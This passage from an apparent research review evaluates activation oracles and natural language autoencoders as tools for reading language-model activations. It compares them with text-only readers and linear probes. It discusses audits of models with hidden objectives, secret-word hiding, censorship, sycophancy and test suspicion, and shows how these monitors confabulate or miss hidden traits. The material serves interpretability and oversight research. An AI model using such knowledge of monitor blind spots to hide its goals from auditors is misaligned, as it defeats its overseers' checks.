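Suppose a researcher has 200 transcripts for which she knows the state (the numbers are invented). A judge gets 140 right from the text alone, 150 when also given descriptions written without the activations, and 154 when given the real descriptions instead. The real descriptions raise accuracy by 7 percentage points, but 5 of those points come from having a second opinion on the text, which doesn't require the activations. The other 2 may be luck. If, compared with the descriptions written without activations, the real ones corrected 10 judgements and spoiled 6, a split at least that uneven would occur 45 per cent of the time even if the activations contributed nothing. If they had corrected 20 and spoiled 6, the figure would be about 1 per cent.

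In principle, the text is always enough, because a model's activations follow from its weights and its input. A reader who could reproduce the target model's computation exactly would learn nothing from a description. Bauer and colleagues note that this could happen in practice, because an activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model, and a similar copy that reads the whole text might compute the same activations itself. How much a description adds therefore depends on the reader it is compared with, and a weak text reader makes a verbalizer look better than it is.

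### A model that reads only the text

Li and colleagues tested verbalizers on six kinds of question that earlier papers had used as evidence for them. In one item, the target model read a fragment about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the verbalizer had to name the official currency. Li and colleagues also put the questions to a model that received the text instead of the activations. The target, the verbalizers and the text-only model all started from Llama-3.1-8B, so they began with the same knowledge.

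| Question | Text only | Verbalizer trained on LatentQA data | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Food's country of origin | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Product's maker | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

The trained verbalizer did significantly better than the text-only model on the two questions about athletes and significantly worse on the one about food. With Ministral, another model of the same size, the averages were 0.68 for text only, 0.61 for the trained verbalizer and 0.27 for Patchscopes. The Patchscopes scores are also unstable. The Patchscopes average on Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran the tests one after another instead of in parallel on separate processors.

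The verbalizer could still add information despite the equal averages, because two sources can each be right 64 per cent of the time but on different questions. Whitehead's judges used each source alone and then both together, whereas Li and colleagues compared the sources only separately. The verbalizer's lead on athletes might reflect added information, or it might come from the 20-token scoring rule, which penalizes a wordy text-only model. The comparison does show that a good score on these questions is no evidence that a verbalizer has used information beyond the text.

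### Answering from recovered text

A verbalizer doesn't receive the text, so Li and colleagues checked whether the activations preserve enough of it to answer the questions. They trained models on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct each passage from its activations at layer 15. They then gave the reconstructions to an ordinary Llama model and asked it the six kinds of question.

Reconstructions from the activations at every position were nearly word for word. Answers based on them averaged 0.64, the same as the trained verbalizer's, although they were again worse on athletes. Reconstructions from a single activation kept a sentence's structure but not its details. "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" came back as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Answers based on such reconstructions averaged 0.31 with the better of two reconstruction models. Patchscopes had averaged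 0.38 with an injection attempt at every layer, but about 0.10 with an attempt at only one.

Text inversion is therefore enough to explain most of the scores. That doesn't prove the verbalizers worked this way, because a verbalizer that read the target model's conclusion would often give the same answer. Telling the two explanations apart requires cases where the target model has learned something that the text and the verbalizer's knowledge would not suggest.

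### When the two models know different things

To create such cases, Li and colleagues used the 72 invented people mentioned earlier, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They trained target models on 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person. The verbalizers never saw these texts. In the test, the target model read only "My name is" followed by a name, and the verbalizer had to state a fact about that person.

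They made three versions of the facts. In one, the facts fit the stereotype that the name suggests. In another, they shuffled the facts among the people, and in the last they made up both the names and the facts. The table gives the Llama scores for country of origin:

| Facts | Example | Text only | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | Mohammad Aziz, Pakistan, cricket | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
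| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, France, skiing | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, Veloria, zephyrball | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the stereotyped facts, the trained verbalizer was twice as accurate as the text-only model. With Ministral the gap was larger, at 1.00 to 0.03. Both advantages disappeared when the facts were shuffled. The text-only models had scored lower mainly because they refused to answer or used up their 20 tokens on pleasantries, while the verbalizers had learned to answer briefly. A verbalizer can therefore beat a text-only model by a wide margin without reading any of the target model's knowledge.

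Li and colleagues also scored the answers against the set of facts that the target model had not learned. When the target had learned the shuffled facts, the trained verbalizer named the learned country 3 per cent of the time and the stereotypical country 94 per cent of the time. It evidently recovered the person's name from the activations and guessed the country from the name. If asked what this target knew about Mohammad Aziz, it would very probably have answered "Pakistan", although the target had learned "France".

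Li and colleagues next taught the fantasy facts to the verbalizers too, in a larger version with 200 people and at most ten possible answers to each question. The trained verbalizer now averaged 0.24 and Patchscopes 0.35. But the averages were just as high, at 0.27 and 0.37, when the target was an ordinary Llama model that had never been trained on anything about these people. The researchers argue that a faithful verbalizer would have scored 0 with that target. This is a little strict, since a verbalizer that has learned the possible answers will sometimes give the right one by chance, but the scores should still have fallen.

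These experiments are strong evidence that verbalizers fill gaps from their own knowledge, but weaker evidence that they would miss a fact the activation did contain, because the activations may barely have encoded the facts being tested. The fantasy-trained target had learned the facts, since it could complete a sentence about a person's country correctly 86 per cent of the time. But it may not retrieve the country while reading a sentence that only introduces the person by name. A linear probe on the activations from the 200-person version averaged only 0.25 accuracy, compared with 0.10 for guessing among ten equally common answers.

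Karvonen and colleagues got more encouraging results with activation oracles. They built their own shuffled version with 100 people and used oracles that had not learned the facts. The oracles for open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the same models without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 per cent of the time. Some of the correct answers probably came from what the target model had learned, since the input contained only a name and the shuffling had made names uninformative. An oracle may also be better at guessing popular foods and sports. Giving it activations from the original model, which never learned the facts, would show how often it guesses right.

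Li and colleagues suggest a more general test that doesn't require invented people. A researcher collects inputs to which the target and the verbalizer give different answers when each reads the text. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer once it receives the target's activations, it is probably using information from them.

### Oracles without activations

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues ran an oracle without activations. The target models were versions of Qwen3, which had learned facts about politically sensitive topics in China but often denied them or refused to discuss them. The researchers asked whether the model was hiding information about Falun Gong, the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the detention of Uyghurs. For comparison, they also gave the transcripts to an ordinary copy of Qwen.

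| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Qwen reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tiananmen | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Uyghurs | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The oracle detected censorship in 5 of 9 tests with activations and 7 of 9 without them. Nine tests are too few to show that the activations hurt its performance, but the results give no reason to credit them with the five detections. The oracle began as a copy of Qwen, so it already knew the censored facts. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that its training also made it more willing to state them. The oracle distinguished sensitive topics from banal ones every time, but anyone could have done so by reading the prompts.

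### Why a model is about to change its mind

The same researchers ran a much larger comparison on backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops and reconsiders. In one case, Qwen3-32B wrote that the final result should be −4006, then continued, "Wait, but let me verify the last step again". The oracle received activations from the words around such points and answered questions about what the model was unsure of, what information it lacked and what alternatives it was considering.

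Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 of these points, choosing ones where the preceding text did not make the reason obvious. They judged about 230 of the oracle's answers (10 per cent) to be both correct and specific. They then removed the cases that a language model could also answer from the preceding text. About 100 remained (roughly 5 per cent of the total), so more than half of the oracle's successes needed no activation.

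The oracle also did better than the other text comparisons in the study. A language model that saw only the words at the tested position got none of 181 cases right, and 51 when it could also see the user's prompt. But the filter that left 100 cases counted only those the oracle got right and the text reader got wrong. If the text reader was also right in many cases where the oracle was wrong, the oracle could still have lowered the accuracy of someone who used both, as the Rorschach sometimes did. Some of the 100 may also be lucky guesses, and running the oracle on activations from unrelated problems would reveal this.

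Even if all 100 were real readings of the activation, a researcher would have trouble using them. About nine in ten of her 2,300 answers would be wrong or vague, and she couldn't pick out the good ones without already knowing why the model had changed its response.

Bauer and colleagues report a better result on their own backtracking test, described earlier, with the smaller Qwen3-8B. The oracle's explanations were as good as those of Qwen3-8B reading the full text when the oracle received activations from about 20 positions, and better when it received them from 50. But the oracle was trained to answer many kinds of questions about a model's activations, while the text reader had no special training.

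A fairer comparison would train the text reader as well. Early in their project, Bauer and colleagues gave a model the same training as an oracle, but with the preceding text in place of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle. They are too unsure of this run to offer it as strong evidence, and they published no figures. They say that if the result held up across tasks, oracles would still be useful for finding out what a particular activation contains, but would be no better than text readers for monitoring a model.

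### Linear probes

A linear probe also reads activations, but it can't add knowledge of its own. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. It can therefore show whether a verbalizer has missed information in the activation.

Jakkli and colleagues made this comparison for sycophancy, using everyday moral dilemmas on which a hint about the user's opinion reliably changed Qwen's answer. The model's written reasoning justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle's AUC for distinguishing the influenced replies from the others was about 0.55, or 0.60 when it received activations from the whole reply. A probe's AUC was 0.77.

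The probe's advantage is less impressive than it looks because the researchers measured it on the probe's training examples. A probe has a weight for every number in the activation, several thousand in this model. When there are fewer examples than weights, a probe can usually fit even random labels. Jakkli and colleagues acknowledge that 0.77 is likely an overestimate, and measuring by how much would require new examples.

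The oracle's score of 0.55 is also disputed. Bauer and colleagues attribute such weak results to the oracle's tendency to answer "No", but this explains the score only if Jakkli and colleagues calculated it from yes-or-no answers rather than probabilities.

The two methods performed similarly in other comparisons. On the fantasy facts, the trained verbalizer averaged 0.24 and the probe 0.25. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles specifically for a set of difficult tasks about models' reasoning and found that the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never significantly outperformed them.

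Someone who already has labelled examples of a state will therefore usually do as well with a probe as with a verbalizer, and the probe takes far less compute to run and can't confabulate. But a probe detects only what it was trained to detect. A verbalizer is more likely to add information when the researcher has no labelled examples or doesn't yet know what to look for.

### Where the activation added something

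The clearest case of an oracle adding information beyond the text is the faint pirate vector described earlier, which the oracle detected but a language model reading the reply did not. No text reader could have done much better, because at a strength of 0.15 the vector had barely affected the words. The reply did not turn into pirate talk until the strength reached 0.5. This is good evidence that an oracle can detect a concept that the text doesn't reveal, but it concerns only one conspicuous, injected concept.

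Secret words are a somewhat more natural case. The oracles that Karvonen and colleagues tested named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. But the researcher also has the target model and can try to trick it into revealing the word. In the best method of this kind, the researcher writes the beginning of a user's message, such as "The secret is", and the model finishes it. The oracles matched or beat such methods on two of three tests with secret-keeping models. Karvonen and colleagues also ran an informal experiment on detecting a model's false statements, but simple prompting worked well, so an oracle may not be worth the effort for that task.

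Another favourable result is weaker. In the small multiple-choice test described earlier, the oracle scored 66 per cent and a language model that saw only a word or two scored 47. A model given the whole transcript would have been a stronger baseline.

The oracle also beat a language model at predicting neighbouring words in the target's reasoning. On an overlap score from 0 to 1, it got 0.38 to the language model's 0.30 for the words that followed, and 0.45 to 0.20 for the words that came before. Its lead was larger for the earlier words, which a researcher can read directly.

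### Audits with and without descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closest to repeating Whitehead's design with a verbalizer. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with the hidden objective, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited supposed biases in reward models. The agent could always talk to the model, and in some runs it could also search the training data, read descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, or use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features from a fixed dictionary. The agent succeeded if it established in its report that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon.

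| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding descriptions |
|---|---|
| None | The agent could find the root cause |
| All of it | The agent found the root cause more often |
| Only the pretraining part, which contained the invented documents | No benefit |

In a typical success without training data, the agent asked for a recipe and noticed that the model had added chocolate. It then read descriptions of the activations from the reply and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any condition. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the chocolate to the other odd behaviours.

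Descriptions gave no benefit in the last condition because the agent could search for "reward model" and find the invented documents almost immediately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the descriptions almost a distraction there. Agents that could search all the data did worse than agents that could search only the pretraining part, because they assumed that the fault came from later training and looked mainly there. When agents could search all the data, the descriptions helped partly by making up for this bad search strategy, so a better agent might have gained less from them. The descriptions didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

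These audits are the best evidence so far that descriptions can add something useful. They are less informative about the activations because the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model. This hardly matters to an auditor, since any knowledge the copy started with was also in the audited model. But it matters to anyone claiming that the model was thinking about reward-model biases as it wrote the recipe. A useful control would be to feed activations from the ordinary Haiku 3.5, which was never trained on the documents, to the same verbalizer. If the descriptions still mentioned reward-model biases, the verbalizer's weights would be the likely source.

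### What a verbalizer can infer from one activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a reason to trust an autoencoder's description more than a text reader's answer. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model suspected a test while it was replying. If she shows the model the transcript afterwards and asks, it could combine clues from the whole conversation and reach a suspicion it didn't have at the time. A strategically deceptive model might also lie. An autoencoder's verbalizer receives one activation and not the conversation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that it has less opportunity to draw its own conclusions.

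A verbalizer can't reason from details it never receives. When Li and colleagues reconstructed the sentence about Pizza Hut Park from one activation, the reconstruction lost the stadium. Descriptions are also limited to fewer than 500 tokens, and many of the activations used in training came from longer contexts, so the verbalizer could not have learned simply to copy out the whole input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find, however, that descriptions sometimes quote sentences from it.

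But a verbalizer can make an unwarranted inference even without the whole conversation. In the experiment with shuffled facts, the target model had read only one short sentence, and the verbalizer still inferred a nationality from the name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbalizer could in principle describe something the activation doesn't encode. They regard this as the most worrying difference from probes and sparse autoencoders, whose simple operations leave less room for invention.

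The argument is therefore stronger when a conclusion depends on clues scattered through a long transcript than when a single word would suggest it. The description "this is a safety evaluation" is poor evidence of the model's suspicion if the activation comes from a sentence containing the word "benchmark". It is better evidence if a text reader given only the surrounding paragraph finds no sign of a test. Even then, the activation may reflect a single telling word from earlier in the transcript. The researcher can check for this by giving the text reader each earlier paragraph separately and asking whether it suggests a test.

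## Find out what training and questions have put into the answer

Part of a description may come from neither the activation nor the input text. The examples a verbalizer was trained on and the questions researchers ask it can both add words that seem to describe the target model. Psychologists who gave projective tests also influenced the answers, often without meaning to.

### How examiners changed the answers

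The psychologist Joseph Masling reviewed the evidence in 1960 and published an experiment on examiners' expectations in 1965. He taught graduate students to give the Rorschach, telling some that experienced examiners get more human than animal figures from the people they test, and others the opposite. The two groups' records then differed in the direction he had suggested. Tape recordings revealed no examiner encouraging the expected answers in words, so Masling suspected they had done so through posture, gestures and facial expressions. However, an attempt to repeat a similar finding about the TAT with hospital inpatients failed.

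The official procedure also affects the answers. In *The effect of administration method*, Blais, Norman and colleagues gave the Rorschach to 20 women by both Exner's method and David Rapaport's older one, varying the order. Exner's method drew significantly more answers that involved colour or shading, and more that combined several such features. An examiner who used the older method with Exner's norms would therefore tend to find too little colour and shading in ordinary people's records.

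In *Simulation of Psychopathy on Rorschach Responses of Institutionalized Individuals*, Seamons, Howell and colleagues (1978) tested 48 inmates in Utah under different instructions. Several scores changed with the instructions and others stayed stable, so psychologists had to measure the effect of instructions separately for each score, as they did with validity. Lilienfeld and colleagues complain that most projective techniques, as clinicians use them, lack standard materials and instructions.

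A researcher can fully standardize how she questions a verbalizer, because it can't see her facial expressions and she can repeat each question word for word. She has much less control over what the verbalizer learned to write during training.

### The guesses an autoencoder starts from

Before a natural language autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, both of its models train on summaries of texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write these summaries. Their prompt asked Opus to name the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next, focusing on what the model must be "thinking about" where the text breaks off. The last feature had to describe the very end of the text. For a passage that stopped at "the Annals of the Jos", Opus wrote that the name of the Joseon dynasty had to be completed before anything else.

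Opus saw only the text, so its summaries are guesses about a model's internal state. The verbalizer then learns to produce such guesses when it receives an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases. They wrote it this way because they wanted the verbalizer to start close to its eventual task. They tried to limit the biases by using mostly ordinary text and few chats, since a chat would have invited Opus to guess at an assistant's motives, but they did not study the effect carefully. At least the style of the summaries, short paragraphs with topic headings, persisted through all the later training.

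Denamganaï cites an experiment in which a judge found only 7.6 per cent of an autoencoder's claims plausible. It belongs to a set of 2026 experiments on how much these guesses matter. The researchers used Anthropic's released code to train autoencoders for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, and varied only the guesses that Claude wrote. With ordinary guesses, the finished autoencoder explained 70 per cent of the variance in the activations.

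In the simplest experiment, the researchers added the same sentence to every guess: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." They chose an opinion that nobody could suspect Qwen of holding. After training on the starting examples, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with this sentence. Reconstruction training then removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps, or about 12 per cent of that stage. The researchers attribute this to the 150-token limit on descriptions, since a sentence that is the same for every activation uses up tokens without helping the reconstructor.

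They next made the irrelevant material harder to separate from the rest by telling Claude to work a love of Carthage into every guess. Claude did this through metaphors, such as comparing the momentum of a list to Carthage's "legendary merchant networks". Carthage still appeared in 9 per cent of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6 per cent after 200. At the end, 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it, one in a reference to Carthage College, and neither expressed any affection for it.

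These results are reassuring about only one kind of bias. Training removed the Carthage material because it took up space and carried no information about the activation. A bias that varies with the text could survive. If the starting guesses described every exam-like passage with the words "the model suspects a test", for example, those words would help the reconstructor by indicating that the passage looked like an exam. Training could therefore leave them in place even if the target model never suspected anything.

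### False descriptions that reconstruct well

In the most revealing experiment, the researchers began training the autoencoder on falsehoods. They told Claude to identify the important features of each text and then, instead of stating them, to write something related but entirely false. One text advertised a workshop in Amsterdam on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art. Claude wrote that arpilleras came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. However, Claude sometimes wrote things that were true, and it almost always quoted the end of the text correctly, in this case the word "wheat".

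To measure the effect, the researchers collected descriptions of activations from 1,000 new texts and had Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions into claims and score each one for truth, with generous partial credit. They called a claim plausible if it was true of the text. Nobody could check whether it was also true of the model's computation.

| Measure | Started on ordinary guesses | Started on false descriptions |
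|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the starting examples | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the starting examples | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end of reconstruction training, the two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, although 99.3 per cent of the claims from the one that started on falsehoods were implausible. The training made that autoencoder's claims slightly more truthful, but the ordinary one's share of plausible claims fell by nearly two thirds while its reconstruction scores steadily improved. Someone who looked only at those scores would have missed the decline.

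One of the researchers' two explanations is that a few true details account for most of the reconstruction. Claude's false descriptions still quoted the last word correctly, and earlier work had found that removing the paragraph about the last token ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two barely affected it. To test this explanation, they trained another autoencoder on starting guesses that contained only that paragraph. It reached 0.67 with less training. If the explanation is right, a good score may mostly reflect information about how the text ends, which a researcher can see for herself.

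The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. If the verbalizer writes "Portuguese" whenever a text is about Latin America, the reconstructor can learn that "Portuguese" stands for Latin America. This would be a private code of the kind Denamganaï considered. Paraphrasing the descriptions might not expose it, because a paraphrase of a sentence about Portuguese fishing villages still mentions Portugal.

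The first explanation has better evidence because the researchers tested it directly, but both could be true. In one example, a text about an exercise routine that used a training machine, both autoencoders correctly identified the general theme and the truncated last word "exer" but invented nearly everything else. The autoencoder whose training started on falsehoods described the text as a book.

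It is uncertain how far this applies to larger models, because the researchers used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic had used. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, whereas in the Qwen experiment it rose. Their autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 also produced far more true claims than the one for Qwen, especially about themes, although its reconstruction score was lower (it explained 0.61 of the variance, compared with 0.70). Different judges scored the two, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the result is hard to explain if reconstruction measures truth.

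Early runs at Anthropic support the same conclusion. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left out the starting examples, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text while the variance explained kept rising.

A high reconstruction score shows that a description carries information about the activation in a form that one particular reconstructor can use. The description's claims may still be false, and a person who reads the words in their ordinary sense may not get the same information. Whether the claims are true seems to depend heavily on the starting examples, and the reconstruction score doesn't measure that.

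A researcher who wants to rely on a kind of claim can therefore vary the starting examples. To check claims that a model suspects it is being tested, she could train one autoencoder on ordinary summaries and another on summaries with every reference to tests, beliefs and suspicion removed. If the second autoencoder's descriptions still refer to suspicion, those references can't simply have been learned from its starting examples. If they don't, the result is ambiguous, because its verbalizer may never have learned to describe suspicion. This check takes a lot of computing for large models; reconstruction training for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

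### Training data that rewards guessing

Activation oracles train on questions and answers rather than reconstruction, but they have a similar problem. Bauer and colleagues examined the LatentQA data, which the first oracles trained on, and concluded that it probably encourages vagueness. Each item pairs activations from a complicated prompt with a question about a specific detail of that prompt. The activations often don't contain the detail in a form an oracle could easily recover. Training still rewards the oracle for giving the written answer, so it learns to guess.

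An invented example shows how. Suppose that half of the training instructions ask for a pirate, 30 per cent for a poet and 20 per cent for a lawyer, and that the activations don't reveal which. If an oracle gives the three answers probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, its average loss is

−(0.5 log p₁ + 0.3 log p₂ + 0.2 log p₃)

This is smallest when the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The oracle has then learned how common each answer is, but nothing about reading activations. When it has to give its most probable answer, it will say "like a pirate" every time, in the same confident wording as the training answers. If many of those answers also contained a phrase such as "in a distinctive style", the phrase would be a safe choice for any activation. Such training can produce both the vague answers and the specific, made-up ones that Jakkli and colleagues found.

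Bauer and colleagues also object that LatentQA's questions are about the user's prompt, not the model's own reasoning. To make their replacement questions, they gave another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a piece of the target model's reasoning. They told it to split the piece in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the first part's activations.

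This change alone raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310. It was the largest single improvement, and all the changes together brought the score to 0.435. Training the oracle to predict words in the target model's own writing instead of web text raised the original score only to 0.274 by itself. But Sonnet can only judge whether a question seems answerable from the activations, and where it judges wrongly, the new data still rewards guessing.

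Too much training on another task can even make an oracle ignore the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some models to reproduce the words before an activation and then taught them to answer questions. Models trained on two or three million examples of the first task failed a test about hints in a prompt, trying to reproduce the preceding words instead of answering.

### What the question supplies

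A pointed question gives a verbalizer material for a plausible answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned the verbalizer from their autoencoder for Opus 4.6 into an oracle and tested it on replies that the model had deliberately made worse for safety reasons. One reply concerned a way to bypass electronic locks. The oracle's answer did not mention safety. It said, in the same tone as a correct answer, that users choose the brand name "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable.

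Autoencoders also invent things, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find oracles' inventions harder to detect, because an oracle can build a false answer around the question. A description that doesn't answer a particular question has no such cue to build on. The researchers give the example of English prompts that Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. If they had asked an oracle whether the model thought the user was Russian, it could easily have guessed "yes". The autoencoder mentioned Russian without being asked about languages, and the researchers doubt they would have thought to ask.

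An unprompted mention therefore deserves more weight than the same words in reply to a pointed question. How much more depends on how often each occurs with activations from unrelated texts. In an invented example, a researcher gives an oracle 200 activations from transcripts that she suspects of concealment and 200 from similar transcripts that she doesn't. She counts the answers that mention concealment:

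| Question | Suspected transcripts | Comparison transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the model doing here?" | 22 (11%) | 2 (1%) |
| "Is the model concealing something, and what?" | 118 (59%) | 104 (52%) |

The neutral question is the better test because its answers separate the suspected transcripts from the others, even though they mention concealment much less often. The pointed question produces over five times as many mentions in the suspected transcripts, so the researcher would have preferred it if she had looked only at those. But it produces nearly as many mentions in the other transcripts, and the difference of 7 percentage points could easily be due to chance with samples of this size.

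Neutral questions miss many cases, and they don't remove the influence of training on the answer. If the examples an autoencoder was first trained on were full of remarks about what the text requires next, it will make such remarks unprompted, so they are weak evidence of what the activation contains. The mention of Russian was better evidence because summaries of English texts seldom refer to it.

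A researcher should ask the neutral question first and keep the answer, even if a pointed question later gives a more interesting one. If she needs a pointed question, she can also ask one that assumes the opposite. In the example above, she would ask both why the model is concealing something and why it is being open. If the oracle gives a fluent reason each time, it is building on the questions, and neither reason is evidence. She can also ask about something she knows to be absent, such as the model's plans for a meeting nobody has mentioned, to see how readily the oracle's answers follow a question's assumptions.

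### Oracles that miss what they trained on

A verbalizer's origin can also make it leave things out of its answers. An auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something might train an oracle on that model, expecting the oracle to become a specialist in it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, from July 2026, reports that this can make the oracle worse at finding what the model hides.

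The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). Some copies gave helpful hints without saying the word, and others refused attempts to extract it. The researchers then trained an activation oracle on each copy's activations, with the same questions and answers every time. The table shows how often different oracles recovered the word from the copies that gave hints and had trained on nothing but the word game:

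| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding another word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracles trained on word-hiding models did worse in general, and on average they did worst when the model under test hid the same word as the model they had trained on. The researchers also trained models to hide both "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on a leaf-hiding model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on a moon-hiding model did the reverse. Both oracles received the same activations, so the oracles must have caused the failure. All the oracles did worse, and differed less from each other, on models trained to refuse attempts to extract the word.

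The information evidently reached the failing oracles. A linear probe on their activations near the last layers could identify the hidden word far more often than the 20 per cent expected by chance. That alone would be weak evidence, because the probe might be detecting which fine-tuned model the activations came from rather than the word itself. But when the researchers undid the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 only, the probability of the correct word rose again. So training seems to have changed how those layers process the word before the oracle answers.

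The failing oracles often gave a wrong word with high confidence, so an auditor can't rely on low confidence to warn her of errors. Agreement between repeated answers won't help her either if the oracle consistently fails to give the right word.

An oracle built from a secretive model might have inherited that model's tendency not to say the word. Experiments by Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues suggest this is unlikely to be the full explanation. Their models openly showed an unusual preference, either for Italian food or for submarines in military contexts. For each preference, they had seven versions of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, trained in different ways to show it equally often. They built one oracle from an Italian-food model, one from a submarine model and one from an ordinary version with neither preference, then gave each oracle activations from prompts unrelated to food or submarines.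 Another language model tried to infer the preference from the oracles' answers.

The Italian-food oracle was consistently the worst at detecting the preference for Italian food, however the tested model had acquired it, but it detected the submarine preference about as well as the ordinary oracle did. The submarine oracle showed the opposite pattern. When the researchers repeated the secret-word test on Gemma-2-9B, they again found that oracles built from a word-hiding model were much worse at reading that model.

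Fornasiere and colleagues propose an explanation, which they call an intuition and not a precise account. They divide the activation for a text x into parts:

h(x) = m + q(x) + d(x)

Here m is the model's average activation, d(x) is the part specific to the text, and q(x) is the part that carries the preference, such as a signal for Italian food that is stronger when the text mentions cooking. The training answers describe only the text, so they depend on d(x), and the oracle learns to ignore m and q(x). An oracle built from an ordinary model does not learn to ignore q(x), because q(x) is absent from the activations it is trained on.

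If this is right, it also helps explain why activation oracles did so well at finding secret words in earlier work. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on the original model and tested them on versions with an added secret. Training a model to hold a secret seems to add a fairly constant vector, which was new to those oracles. An oracle that had met the same vector in every training example would have learned to treat it as background. An auditor therefore can't use high scores on implanted secrets to predict how an oracle will perform on a trait the model already had when the oracle was built from it.

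An important contrary result comes from the autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to audit a model with a hidden objective. The autoencoder started as a copy of that model, but its descriptions still named the objective. They did so even for ordinary prompts, such as a request for an omelette recipe, and generally more often as training went on. The difference may come from the training, which rewards an autoencoder for describing anything that varies between activations, whether or not someone wrote a question about it. Training would therefore reward mentioning q(x) wherever q(x) is unusually strong. It would not reward mentioning a part that never varies, because the reconstructor can supply that part itself. Nobody has tested this explanation, and a single audit can't show that autoencoders are free of the problem.

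The evidence on oracles is limited too, since it comes from small models with simple, artificial traits. Fornasiere and colleagues say they studied the worst case, because the models they built oracles from already showed the trait fully. Real traits may develop gradually, and an oracle built from an early version of the model might still detect them later.

### Reading with a verbalizer of different origin

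An auditor can check for such gaps by giving the same activations to a verbalizer built from a different version of the model. A completely different model would be more independent, but the Ministral verbalizer that Li and colleagues trained on Llama activations read them badly. An earlier version of the target model, or a sibling trained for another purpose, is more practical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually build their autoencoders for Claude models from early versions. These autoencoders also appear to work on other versions of the same model, though the team has not studied this carefully. Training another verbalizer takes modest compute for a model the size of Qwen3-8B, since the oracles in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* each took about 18 hours to train on one processor.

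If the verbalizer from the earlier version mentions a trait and the one from the current version doesn't, the current one may have missed the trait or the earlier one may have reported it falsely. The auditor therefore shouldn't assume that the two results cancel out. She should also run the earlier verbalizer on activations from its own source model. If it mentions the trait there too, either that model already had the trait or the verbalizer mentions it whether or not the model has it.

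When neither verbalizer reports a trait, the result is harder to interpret. Some traits arise in the first stage of training, on large collections of text, and every later version of the model inherits them. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that there is then no earlier version without these traits from which to build a verbalizer. A developer would normally train one oracle and use it to audit many versions of a model, so all those audits would miss the same traits. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who tests an oracle also report how it performs on the exact model from which they built it.

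## Calculate how far a report should change one's belief

If deception is rare enough, most of a verbalizer's reports of deception will be false, even if it reports deception in 80 per cent of deceptive transcripts and only 4 per cent of honest ones. Meehl and Rosen (1955) explained this problem to psychologists in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*.

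Psychologists often tested a sign on two groups of about the same size, such as 100 patients with a disorder and 100 people without it. But if only one in 50 of the people a clinic sees has the disorder, most of those who show the sign may be healthy, even if the sign worked well on the equal groups. Meehl and Rosen argued that a test is efficient only if psychologists make more correct decisions with it than they would from the base rates alone, for example by always predicting the more common outcome. For the great majority of published tests, they found it difficult or impossible to tell whether the test met this standard.

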